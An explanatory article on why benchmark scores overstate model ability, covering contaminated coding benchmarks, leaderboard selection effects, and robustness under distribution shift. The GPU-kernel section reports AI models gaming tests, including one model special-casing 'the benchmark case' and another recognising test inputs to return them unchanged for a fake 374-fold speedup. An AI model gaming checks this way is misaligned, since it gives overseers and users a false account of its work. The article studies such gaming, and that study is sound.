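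OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Scores on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, five months after recommending it, OpenAI audited those tasks too. Five software engineers reviewed each task that an earlier step had flagged. The audit found that about 30% of all the tasks were broken, and OpenAI retracted its recommendation. A model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score about 70%, so at least 10 of the 80 points must come from tasks the audit considered broken. Broken tasks can account for at most 30 points of the 57-point rise, so at least 27 points came from sound tasks, though models may have memorised some of those too. OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task, so nobody outside the company can recompute the scores without the broken tasks.

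Ganhotra points out that the launch announcements for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 both mention signs of memorisation on these benchmarks. He also cites work by Riddell, Ni and Cohan on two older programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP, where models did 32% to 62.5% better on the problems most similar to their training data than on the least similar. Memorisation may not explain the whole gap, since problems that often appear online may also be easier.

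### Improvements tuned to the test settings

A model can also fit its answers to a test while taking it, if it sees a score after every attempt. Gallego (2026) studied this in *Gaming Without an Attacker* by having Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 speed up 22 GPU kernels (small programs that run on a graphics chip) for scientific computing and cryptography. In each round, a model revised the best program so far, and the revision replaced that program if it scored higher on a few test settings, such as particular problem sizes. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego ran the final program once on a setting that the search had not used.

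On the test settings, 53 of the final programs were at least 5% faster than the program the search started from. On the held-out settings, 16 of those 53 either fell short of a 5% speedup or gave wrong results, and Gallego traced the cause of each failure.

| Cause | Programs | Example: speed on test settings | Same program on the held-out setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code tuned to the test settings | 9 | 8.14 times the original | 0.90 times the original |
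| Wrong results outside the test settings | 2 | 36.5 times | Wrong output |
| Method suited only to the test data | 3 | 6.87 times | 1.02 times |
| No room for improvement on the held-out setting | 2 | 1.26 times | 1.00 times |

The first example is a cryptographic kernel with a parameter, called the degree, that was 2 in every test setting. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a fast path for degree 2, which it described as "the benchmark case", and left a slower path for all other degrees. The held-out setting had degree 3. The worst slowdown, which Gallego (2026) had already reported in *Metal-Sci*, was in GPT-5.5's program for a Fourier transform. It ran 2.95 times as fast as the original on the test sizes and at less than a quarter of the original speed on the held-out size. Choosing the higher score in each round was enough to produce these programs, without anyone telling the models to exploit the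 test.

The figure of 16 in 53 could be too high or too low. In two of the 16 cases the improvement was real and the chip was already running close to its limit on the held-out setting, which leaves 14 actual failures. But three task descriptions revealed the held-out setting by mistake, and four of the programs that passed had special code for it. When Gallego removed those details and repeated the searches, GPT-5.5's program for one task went from 2.31 times the original program's speed on the held-out setting to 0.68 times. All the runs used one type of chip, with one search for each model and task. Sampling error alone means the failure rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 44%. Some held-out settings also changed the kind of data, so a few of the failures are real gains that didn't transfer.

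Gallego also derives how far repeated use of a test can inflate a score in the worst case. If the test has N independently drawn cases and the search has received k yes-or-no answers about which program is better, then with 95% confidence the measured score exceeds the true one by no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{(k+1)\ln 2+\ln 20}{2N}}$$

as a fraction of the full range of scores. Ten rounds on three settings give 1.33, more than the whole range, so the measured score guarantees nothing. A guarantee to within a tenth of the range would take about 530 settings.

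Fresh settings help only if the model can't guess them. Two of Gallego's checks worked because they used problem sizes of 192 and 1,536, and the models had prepared for powers of two. The check also has to measure speed. All nine programs tuned to the test settings gave correct results on the held-out setting, but eight ran slower than the original. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) describes a simpler case, a kernel for a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Every test input was positive, so GPT-5.5 wrote a program that recognised the test's input format and returned the numbers unchanged. It scored a 374-fold speedup, but a few negative inputs would have shown that the program was wrong.

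### Publishing the best of many versions

Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by public vote, gets fresh questions every day. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Memorising answers helps less there, but a developer can still raise a model's rating by entering many versions and publishing only the best result.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the site had allowed a few companies to do this in private. Meta tested 27 versions in a single month before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. This selection effect shows up when the winner collects new votes and its rating falls back towards its true level. If the versions differ in quality, part of the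 lead is real and will last. The tester also has to make sure that the highly rated version is the one the public can use, which the site did not guarantee.

Data from the site can help a developer in another way. The researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of such data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test with the same kind of prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This is called training on the task format: the model practises the type of question and the style of answer that do well, and doesn't need to see any test questions. Fresh questions of the same type won't reveal the advantage, because the practice helps with them too. It shows only when the format changes or when competing models get the same practice.

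Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its models on the site and had asked the organisers why one of them appeared so rarely. Their data end in April 2025, and the site's rules may have changed since.

### Why rankings can survive when scores do not

In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), the computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He uses rankings to explain how a mistake could drive so much progress. A score of 83% on ImageNet did not carry over even to a careful rebuild of the same test, but the order of the models mostly did, and someone choosing between models needs only the order.

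It is surprising that the order survived ten years of reuse, because by Gallego's formula, 100 yes-or-no comparisons on a test of 1,000 questions could inflate a score by up to 19 points. Recht and colleagues offer two possible reasons why nothing like that happened. One is that researchers may unintentionally follow a rule similar to that of the Ladder, a leaderboard that Avrim Blum and Hardt designed, which reveals a new score only if it clearly beats the best so far. Researchers build on clear improvements and ignore most other results, so they may learn little about the particular test images. The other is that the models were much alike. Their makers trained them by similar methods on the same images, which left few ways to do well on the test images and badly on others.

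Rankings are less reliable between close competitors. The ImageNet models scored from 21% to 83%, and almost any sensible test will rank models spread that widely in a similar order. PNASNet's 0.4-point lead over NASNet disappeared on the new images, where both scored 72.2%. Buyers usually compare models about that close together.

The second reason also fails for language models, because each developer chooses its own training data. On GSM1k, one model could lose 8 points while another with a similar GSM8k score lost none, which is enough to reverse their order. Practice on the task format can also change the order, even when no test question has leaked. In *Training on the test task confounds evaluation and emergence* (2025), Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Hardt argue that one family of models may appear better than another only because its developers gave it more such practice.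 They propose training every model on the same practice material before comparing them, which requires access to the models' parameters or at least a service for further training. A buyer who can only send questions to a finished model can instead put the fresh questions in several formats and check whether the order holds.

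## Measuring robustness beyond what the score predicts

Testing whether a gain holds under different conditions requires data from those conditions, because new questions of the same kind can't show it. But a model's accuracy on this shifted data is a poor measure of its robustness, because better models usually score higher on every test. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on shifted data, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on shifted data, but its accuracy drops by 14 points from the standard test, compared with 5 for the first.

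The size of the drop can also be misleading. On the rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests, later and better models lost less accuracy, so a small drop may only mean that a model scored well on the original test. To tell whether a model is unusually robust, a tester has to know how much accuracy models with the same original score usually lose.

### A line through thousands of models

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 conditions. The classifiers included 78 standard models, 86 that used a method meant to make them robust, and 30 trained on much more data than ImageNet contains. Many of the conditions were synthetic, such as added noise or blur. Seven were natural shifts, which use unaltered images from a different source, such as the rebuilt ImageNet test or frames from videos. For the standard models, ImageNet accuracy predicted accuracy on the rebuilt test almost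 perfectly. Most of the robustness methods did not raise accuracy on natural shifts above what the model's ImageNet accuracy predicted.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, John Miller and colleagues extended the test to more than 3,000 models and several other kinds of data. They trained models on one source, measured each model's accuracy on that source and on a shifted one, and plotted the two results against each other.

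In plain percentages the points tend to follow a curve, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. The researchers therefore rescaled both axes with the probit transform, written Φ⁻¹. The probit of an accuracy p is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% has a probit of 0, 84.1% has a probit of 1, and 97.7% has a probit of 2. A step from 50% to 84.1% therefore counts as much as a step from 84.1% to 97.7%. (Taori and colleagues used the logit, ln(p/(1−p)), which does much the same job.) After rescaling, the points often lay close to a straight line:

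$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{in-distribution accuracy}) + b$$

The table gives R², the share of the variation in rescaled shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Task | Change of conditions | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | Another rebuilt test set, CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet images | Rebuilt test set | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
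| Position of objects in computer-made images | Different lighting and textures | 0.975 |
| Animals photographed by automatic cameras | New camera locations | 0.881 for models first trained on ImageNet, 0.536 for the rest |
| CIFAR-10 images | Random noise added equally in all directions | 0.44 |

On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size or settings, or giving it less of the training data, moved it along the line relating benchmark score to shifted accuracy, but not off it. Networks scored after each pass through the training data also stayed on the line, so training longer on the benchmark's own data raised shifted accuracy as well. This is close to a direct test of premise 3, the claim that benchmark-specific gains use up something that would have helped elsewhere, and the claim fails here. Miller and colleagues found the same pattern with the satellite images and with fog added to the CIFAR-10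 pictures. But other researchers have found datasets on which shifted accuracy falls as the score rises, and some argue that benchmarks on which models fall close to a line are unsuitable for studying robustness.

### Why a line appears and when it breaks

A simple mathematical model shows how such different classifiers could end up on one line. Suppose that inputs from two classes form round clouds centred on μ and −μ, with spread σ in every direction. A linear classifier, which judges an input by how far it lies along some direction θ of length 1, is right with probability Φ(θ·μ/σ). The probit of its accuracy is therefore θ·μ/σ, the strength of the signal it picks up divided by the noise. Now let the shift multiply the signal by α and the noise by γ, and push the centres a distance β in a random direction Δ. The new accuracy satisfies

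$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{in-distribution}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta\cdot\Delta$$

With thousands of dimensions, as in an image, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen beforehand. The last term is then close to zero, and every classifier lies near a line of slope α/γ.

The derivation suggests two reasons models might not fall on the line. First, a model that has trained on other data may have learned something about Δ, in which case the last term no longer vanishes. Second, the shift may change the shape of the clouds. Noise that is equal in all directions does this because real images vary more in some directions than in others. When the researchers instead added noise that varied in the same directions as the images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

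On Camelyon17-WILDS, the tumour benchmark, no precise line relates accuracy at the training hospitals to accuracy at the new one. Models that were 95% accurate on slides from the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the scatter, but strong augmentation, which means altering the training images at random, reduced it. One possible cause is that squares from the same slide look alike, so a test set of many thousands contains far fewer independent examples. Whatever the cause, a hospital choosing among such detectors has to test them on its own slides, because a score of 95% is almost no guide to how they will perform there.

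### Effective robustness

When a line closely fits the relationship between models' in-distribution accuracy and their accuracy on shifted data, it can serve as a baseline for comparison. Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as a model's accuracy on shifted data minus the accuracy the line predicts from its in-distribution accuracy. A positive value means the model does better on shifted data than the line predicts.

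Suppose the line for some shift is probit(shifted) = probit(in-distribution) − 0.5, and two image classifiers perform as follows (the numbers are invented).

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution accuracy | 90% | 94% |
| Its probit | 1.28 | 1.55 |
| Probit minus 0.5 | 0.78 | 1.05 |
| Predicted shifted accuracy | 78.3% | 85.4% |
| Observed shifted accuracy | 78.3% | 80.0% |
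| Effective robustness | 0 | −5.4 points |

A buyer who expects those shifted conditions should take the second model, because it is more accurate under them (80% versus 78.3%), even though its effective robustness is negative. A researcher who wants to know whether the second model's training method protects against the shift can use its effective robustness of −5.4. Other models with the same in-distribution accuracy lose less under the shift, so something about this one made it more fragile than usual. The same comparison shows whether an ensemble, a group of models whose answers are combined, is more robust or only more accurate.

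Effective robustness is a poor basis for choosing a model, because a model can improve it by becoming less accurate. Miller and colleagues point out that mixing a model with random guesses lifts it above the line that predicts shifted accuracy from in-distribution accuracy. A model with 94% in-distribution and 85.4% shifted accuracy is exactly on the line. If it guesses at random among 1,000 categories on half of all images, its accuracies fall to about 47% and 43%. The line predicts only 28% shifted accuracy for a model with 47% in-distribution accuracy, so the degraded model has an effective robustness of more than 14 points.

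Taori and colleagues tested models trained on images altered slightly to fool them. On a video test that scores the worst frame in each group of neighbouring frames, these models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But the ones built on ResNet-50, a common network, were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames than a ResNet-50 with ordinary training. Taori and colleagues call this change in accuracy relative robustness, and they regard a method as useful only if both its effective and relative robustness are positive.

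Controlling for the score can also change the explanation of a result. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tests image classifiers under gradually worsening conditions. Larger versions of one model lost less accuracy, but after controlling for in-distribution accuracy, the correlation between size and accuracy under the worsened conditions was −0.36. The larger versions did better because they were more accurate to begin with, and their size gave no extra protection.

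### What moved models above the line

Among the most accurate of the 204 models, the main exceptions to the line had trained on far more data, and their gains were small. One of them, trained using 300 million Google images, lost 7.5 points on the rebuilt ImageNet test instead of the 8.6 that the line predicted. Another model trained on the same 300 million images was slightly below the line, so the amount of data alone did not explain the gains.

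CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match about 400 million web images with their captions, brought much larger gains. It can classify an image zero-shot, meaning without further training, by picking the best-fitting caption, such as "a photo of a banana". *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports that zero-shot versions narrowed the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under distribution shift by up to 75%.

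The researchers then trained a classifier for ImageNet on top of CLIP's features. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, about as much as the field had gained in three years, while average accuracy on the shifted tests fell slightly. Accuracy rose on the rebuilt ImageNet test but fell by 4.7 points on a set of artworks and other renditions and by 3.8 on ObjectNet, a set of objects photographed in varied scenes. This comparison isolates the step that raised the score, and it seems to contradict the CIFAR-10 finding, where more training on the benchmark's data helped everywhere. A likely reason is that CLIP had learned from much broader data and could lose some of that learning when adapted to ImageNet, whereas a network trained only on CIFAR-10 had none to lose. According to *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), models fully retrained on ImageNet were less robust than before but still clearly more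 robust than ordinary ImageNet models.

CLIP differed from earlier models in its use of captions, its training method, and the size and variety of its data. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tested these differences one by one and concluded that the source of the data mattered most for robustness. Models trained with CLIP's method on captioned ImageNet pictures were about as fragile as ordinary ImageNet models.

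Broad data could help because it teaches a model something general, or because it already contains the supposedly unfamiliar images. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) separated these explanations in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as photographs, renditions (such as drawings and paintings) or ambiguous, and used most of them to train a classifier that sorted a collection of 200 million images. From this collection they built a training set of 57 million images, almost all photographs. They cleaned the test sets in the same way, since several supposedly pure sets were mixed. All the models in the table are CLIP models trained on the same number of images.

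| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million photographs | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 57 million random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

CLIP was less than half as accurate on renditions, such as drawings, when its training data contained none. The ratio was about the same when Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated the comparison with as few as 4 million images. Training on photographs did help with drawings, and a model trained on more photographs needed fewer drawings to reach a given accuracy on them. But much of CLIP's apparent ability to handle unfamiliar styles came from training on images in those styles.

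This experiment also measures how much diversity lowers the benchmark score when the amount of data is fixed. Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions lowered the score on photographs by less than one point and raised the score on renditions by 23 points. A developer who chose the training mixture by its score on photographs alone would have picked the worst of the three models for drawings. Premise 3 holds in this case, although the benchmark-specific gain is tiny compared with the loss elsewhere.

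Even very broad training data has gaps. The original CLIP scored only 88% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, while a simple statistical classifier on the raw pixels does better. Its developers searched CLIP's training data and found almost no similar images. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) likewise found that CLIP's advantage over standard models was largely limited to natural shifts.

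Strong pretraining, the broad training before a model is adapted to a task, can also make a later method look better than it is. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) split test images by how closely CLIP matched each one to its correct label before any further training. Recent methods for adapting CLIP to unfamiliar data did very well on the closely matched images and badly on the rest, where one of the newest did slightly worse than a combination of older methods. Some of the poorly matched images may be hard for any model, so the split may somewhat exaggerate the role of pretraining. The result is still a reason to compare adaptation methods only on the same pretrained model.

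### When nobody knows what counts as in-distribution

The line predicts shifted accuracy from accuracy on an in-distribution test, and it is unclear what that test should be for CLIP. Early comparisons used ImageNet, which the older models were trained on but CLIP was not. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that this choice can reverse the result. It compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photos, using the rebuilt ImageNet test as the shifted data. Predicting shifted accuracy from ImageNet accuracy made the YFCC models look more robust, while predicting it from accuracy on held-out YFCC photos favored the ImageNet models. This happened because each group scored low on the other group's training source, which lowered the shifted accuracy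 predicted for it.

Effective robustness can be measured by predicting a model's accuracy on shifted data from its scores on two in-distribution tests, fitting a plane instead of a line. In a comparison on CIFAR-10.2, models trained on ImageNet had an average effective robustness of 3.9 points with one in-distribution test and 0.6 with two. CLIP's apparent advantage also shrank. CLIP's accuracy on shifted data is the same whichever prediction is used, so the change makes no difference to a buyer, but it weakens the claim that CLIP's training method makes models robust.

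The remedy needs a test set for each training source. Outsiders can't build these for most commercial language models because the developers don't publish their training data, but researchers who train their own models can do it more easily. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) describes how to remove the effect of in-domain performance before checking whether language models that do well on one shifted test also do well on another. Without that step, the result would mostly show that better models do better on both.

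### Changing users

Language models also face a shift in what people ask them. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied this with a method called LENS. They took English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024, and divided them by period, region and type of user, with user types based on how early people had joined and how many prompts they sent per day. Pairing different training and test prompts gave 192 splits. They fine-tuned three small open models on each of 27 training sets, which produced 81 models.

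For every split, the paper compares the fine-tuned model with an "oracle", the same base model fine-tuned on other prompts from the test period, group or region. Both models answered 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. Similarity in the table is the MAUVE score, which compares two collections of text. Lower values mean a larger shift, and randomly drawn sets of prompts averaged 0.96.

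| Test prompts come from | Splits | Similarity to training prompts | Lost to oracle | Beat oracle | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A later period | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| A different type of user | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| A different region | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The average loss rate of 73% across the three kinds of shift measures how often the models lost to the oracle, not how far their performance fell. A judge may prefer the oracle's answer almost every time even if it is only slightly better, and two equally good models would each lose about half of the contests that were not ties. Seegmiller and Preum also do not report how the models did on new prompts from their own period, group or region, so nobody can calculate effective robustness from the results.

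The different user types had the most similar prompts, but their loss rate was about twice that of the later periods. This may be partly because both models in the comparison over time had trained on prompts from the early months. A few heavy users may also dominate some of the sets. Heavy users often sent variants of one template, which remain after exact repeats are removed. Among the printed examples, both prompts from Pennsylvania are requests for scripts about college sports. An oracle trained on near-copies of the test prompts would win easily without being better at serving a new group of users. The results are a good reason for a company to test a narrowly fine-tuned model on prompts from new customers, but they don't show how much worse those customers would find it.

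### Similar models and mild shifts

A line fitted to similar models describes only models of that kind. On the animal photographs, models first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained on the photographs alone. A tester who fitted a line only to models without ImageNet training would mistake the usual effect of that training for a special property of the first pretrained model they tested.

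A fitted line can also mislead when it is applied to models whose accuracy is outside the range used to fit it. ImageNet-A is an extreme case. Its makers kept only images that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models weaker than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, while among stronger models each extra point on ImageNet comes with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. A line fitted to the weaker models would therefore make every stronger model look exceptionally robust.

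The shift in a test can also be milder than the one the model meets in use. On tests that contained only photographs, the CLIP model trained on photographs had the same effective robustness as one trained on all kinds of web images, so those results did not reveal its weakness on drawings. Synthetic changes are a doubtful substitute for data from the new conditions. Across the models that Taori and colleagues tested with noise, blur and similar corruptions, effective robustness to those changes had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on the rebuilt ImageNet test. For images altered to fool the model, the correlation was −0.05. Measuring how different the new inputs look is also unreliable, since in LENS the most similar prompts coincided with some of the largest losses. A hospital that plans to use a detector with a new scanner needs enough labelled slides from that scanner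 to estimate accuracy precisely. With 400 slides and an accuracy near 80%, the 95% margin is still about 4 points either way.

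## Finding cases where a higher score costs robustness

On many image tests, models with higher scores are also more accurate on shifted data, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) show that models with higher scores can also be less accurate on shifted data, which is a reason to worry that pursuing a score makes a system brittle. They argue that the usual way of choosing models for study hides these cases.

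### Five patterns

Models with higher in-distribution accuracy do not always have higher accuracy on shifted data. Florian Wenzel and colleagues found four patterns in a large collection of plots comparing the two, and Teney and colleagues added one in which accuracy on shifted data falls as in-distribution accuracy rises.

| Pattern | Shifted accuracy | Likely cause | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
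| Rising | Higher for models with higher scores | The shift is mild | Raise the score |
| Vertical | Very different for models with nearly equal scores | Underspecification: the training data do not settle which cues to use | Choose between models on shifted data, or add information about the task |
| Flat | Low for every model | The shift is so severe that little of what the models learned applies | Get different training data or build in knowledge of the task |
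| Scattered | Varies, as the scores do, with no clear relation | Underspecification in a harder task | As for the vertical pattern |
| Falling | Lower for models with higher scores | Misspecification: training rewards cues that mislead under the shift | Accept a lower score or change the training |

Teney and colleagues expect shifted accuracy to rise with the score under the smallest shifts and to fall or stay flat under larger ones, but they call this ordering informal. Within a single task, shifted accuracy can also rise up to a certain score and then fall.

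### Twenty-five thousand tumour detectors

Their main experiment used the tumour images of Camelyon17-WILDS. The benchmark's makers had trained ten copies of a network that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices in a training run. Teney and colleagues froze all of each network except the last layer, which turns the network's features (the numbers it computes from an image) into a prediction. They retrained that layer with ten new seeds, for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 detectors.

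Detectors trained in this ordinary way are much alike. To get more variety, the researchers also trained 24 last layers at a time with a penalty for relying on the same features:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{classification}}+\lambda\sum_{x}\sum_{i<j}\nabla_h g_i(h)\cdot\nabla_h g_j(h)$$

Here h stands for the features of image x, and the gradient ∇g shows which features would most change a layer's leading output. Two layers that respond to the same features have gradients pointing the same way, which makes the product large. Training therefore pushes the 24 layers to respond to different features. This produced another 24,000 detectors.

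Among the ordinary detectors built on any one network, higher accuracy at the training hospitals usually went with lower accuracy at the new hospital. The effect was small, and the plots that zoom in on these detectors cover only about 2 points of accuracy on each axis. The effect was obvious among the more varied detectors. On some networks, accuracy at the new hospital rose and then fell as accuracy at the training hospitals increased.

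This supports premise 3, the claim that benchmark-specific gains use up something that would have helped elsewhere, but only for detectors built from the same frozen features. Other researchers have added knowledge of the task to their training methods and beaten all of these detectors on both measures. The penalty also produced detectors that a developer would not normally get, and the team applied it only to last layers because training whole networks that way takes too much computation.

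The researchers then tried five more datasets with standard training methods and no such penalty. In four, they found some pattern of robustness falling as scores rose. The pattern was clear for models that sorted research abstracts from a later period into 172 subjects, and for a set of bird pictures that swaps the usual backgrounds between training and test. For yearbook portraits, it appeared only among the most accurate models. For hospital readmission records, robustness mostly rose with scores. In the bird pictures and a set of online comments, robustness was measured as accuracy on the worst group, so those results show a conflict between average accuracy and accuracy on one group.

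### How choosing the best models hides a fall

Suppose a hospital trains a tumour detector twice, with different seeds, and saves three checkpoints from each run (the numbers are invented).

| Run | Checkpoint | Training hospitals | New hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Early | 96.0% | 85% |
| A | Middle | 96.5% | 84% |
| A | Last | 97.0% | 82% |
| B | Early | 96.1% | 75% |
| B | Middle | 96.6% | 74% |
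| B | Last | 97.1% | 72% |

In both runs, the last one-point gain in score comes with a 3-point drop at the new hospital. A tester who keeps only the last checkpoint of each run sees two detectors that score almost the same but differ by 10 points under shift, which looks like the vertical pattern. Plotting all six checkpoints together doesn't help much, because the gap between the runs is much larger than the drop within each. A developer who picks the detector with the highest score gets the one that does worst at the new hospital.

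Teney and colleagues did the same with their real data, keeping only the ordinary detectors retrained for ten passes and putting all ten networks in one plot. The falling pattern gave way to a vertical line, as in the study by Wenzel and colleagues. They criticise another comparison of image networks for discarding every model below the best in-distribution accuracy, because it could not have found a model that was more robust but scored lower. A third study reported no relation between the two accuracies, but it had tuned all its methods to score 98% to 99%, which left almost no variation in score that could reveal one.

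Some reviewers replied that the finding was unsurprising and that nobody had claimed the rising pattern was universal. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* responds in its supplement by quoting advice from earlier papers, including that "the main focus should be to improve the ID classification error". The experiments refute that as general advice, but they don't show how often it fails, which Teney and colleagues say is hard to estimate.

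### A cue that helps in one hospital and hurts in another

A spurious feature is a cue that predicts the right answer in one data source but misleads in another. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to detect collapsed lungs from medical images. Many patients with the condition already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube scores well on such images but can miss patients who haven't been diagnosed yet.

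Teney and colleagues use a linear model to show how such a cue produces the falling pattern. In the model, the answer depends on a stable feature in the same way everywhere. The spurious feature equals the answer plus noise, and the amount of noise differs between sources. They prove that adding the spurious feature to a regression lowers the error on the training source, and raises it on the other source if the noise there differs enough.

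For a small numerical case, suppose a model estimates how ill a patient is from a tissue measurement and from the amount of treatment the patient is receiving. The tissue measurement is off by an error with a variance of 1 at every hospital. The error in using treatment as a guide has a variance v, which is 0.25 at the training hospital, where doctors follow one protocol closely. It is 0.35 at a similar hospital and 4 at a hospital with different habits. If the model gives treatment a weight of w and tissue a weight of 1 − w, and the errors are independent, its mean squared error is

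$$(1-w)^2+v\,w^2$$

| Weight on treatment | Error at the training hospital | Error at a similar hospital | Error at a different hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 1.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 2.60 |

Training on the first hospital's data gives treatment a weight of 0.8, which minimizes the error there. At the different hospital, the best weight is 0.2. Raising the weight to 0.2 lowers the error at both hospitals, but between 0.2 and 0.8, each increase lowers the error at the training hospital and raises it at the different one. This trade-off gets steadily worse as the weight rises. Going from 0.6 to 0.8 lowers the error by only 0.05 at the training hospital and raises it by 1.00 at the different one, so a developer who stopped a little short of the best score would avoid most of the harm.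 In this example, a change in noise hurts only if the noise increases. The model would do better than in training at a hospital where treatment followed severity even more closely.

A cue does more damage when its meaning is reversed than when it becomes noisy. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial spurious cues to clinical data and reversed what they indicated in the test. When the cue was extremely strong in training, models with standard training relied on it completely and did worse than chance. Methods designed to handle data from new sources did significantly better only in these extreme cases, and they still performed poorly.

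A falling pattern can have causes other than a spurious cue. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that noisy data combined with nuisance features can be enough to produce this pattern in both synthetic and real datasets.

### When the score cannot tell two models apart

In the treatment example, one model gets the best score and another performs best at the different hospital. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural conflict. They contrast it with underspecification, where training can yield many models that score equally well but perform differently under shift. One of their examples of a conflict is a skin cancer detector that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. The surgeons may have known things the photograph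 doesn't show, so a model that ignores the ink can't reach the best possible score.

Underspecification would arise if, for example, every tumour in the training slides had both an unusual shape and an unusual colour. A detector could use the shape, the colour or any mixture of the two and get the same score. If another hospital's stain changes the colours, only the detectors that rely on shape still work. A training procedure that responds only to the score does not select for them, and which detector it returns can depend on the random seed.

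This gives a way to distinguish the two problems. Models from identical training runs should show the same defects if the conflict is structural, but under underspecification they should score alike and differ on stress tests, which probe particular behaviours. D'Amour and colleagues therefore retrained models while changing only choices that don't affect the score, such as the random seed. Stress-test results varied in all the areas they studied, which included medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. Teney and colleagues cite a similar result by McCoy and colleagues, in which copies of the language model BERT trained with different seeds scored about the same on a standard reasoning test but very differently on a harder one.

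D'Amour and colleagues used three kinds of stress test. A stratified test compares accuracy between groups in ordinary test data, such as patients of different ages. A shifted test uses data from a changed source. A contrastive test alters one thing in an input and checks whether the output responds as it should. For the tumour detector, a tester could recolour a slide without altering the cells. If the output changed, that would show that the detector relied on colour.

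When models tie on the score, choosing the robust one need not lower the score, so premise 3 fails. The developer's problem is then not knowing which model is robust. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) proposes measuring how much information is missing by training as many models as possible that perform similarly in-distribution but behave differently on shifted data. The more such models there are, the less the training data determine the solution. The paper also warns that a model may do well on one shifted test by accident, so success at one new hospital is weak evidence that the model will succeed at a second.

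### Adversarial robustness and accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model fail. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues constructed a problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate on ordinary inputs and robust to such alterations.

In a numerical example, each input belongs to one of two classes and contains a strong cue, equal to +1 or −1, that indicates the right class 95% of the time. It also contains 10,000 weak cues, which each average +0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other, with random noise that has a standard deviation of 1. A single weak cue is almost useless, but averaging all of them reduces the noise to 0.01, and the average indicates the right class 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every cue by 0.06 can turn an average of +0.03 into −0.03, which reduces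 accuracy to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong cue stays at 95%, because the attack is far too small to turn +1 into −1. Unlike the chest tube, the weak cues are a sound guide to the answer under ordinary conditions, and ignoring them lowers accuracy by almost 5 points.

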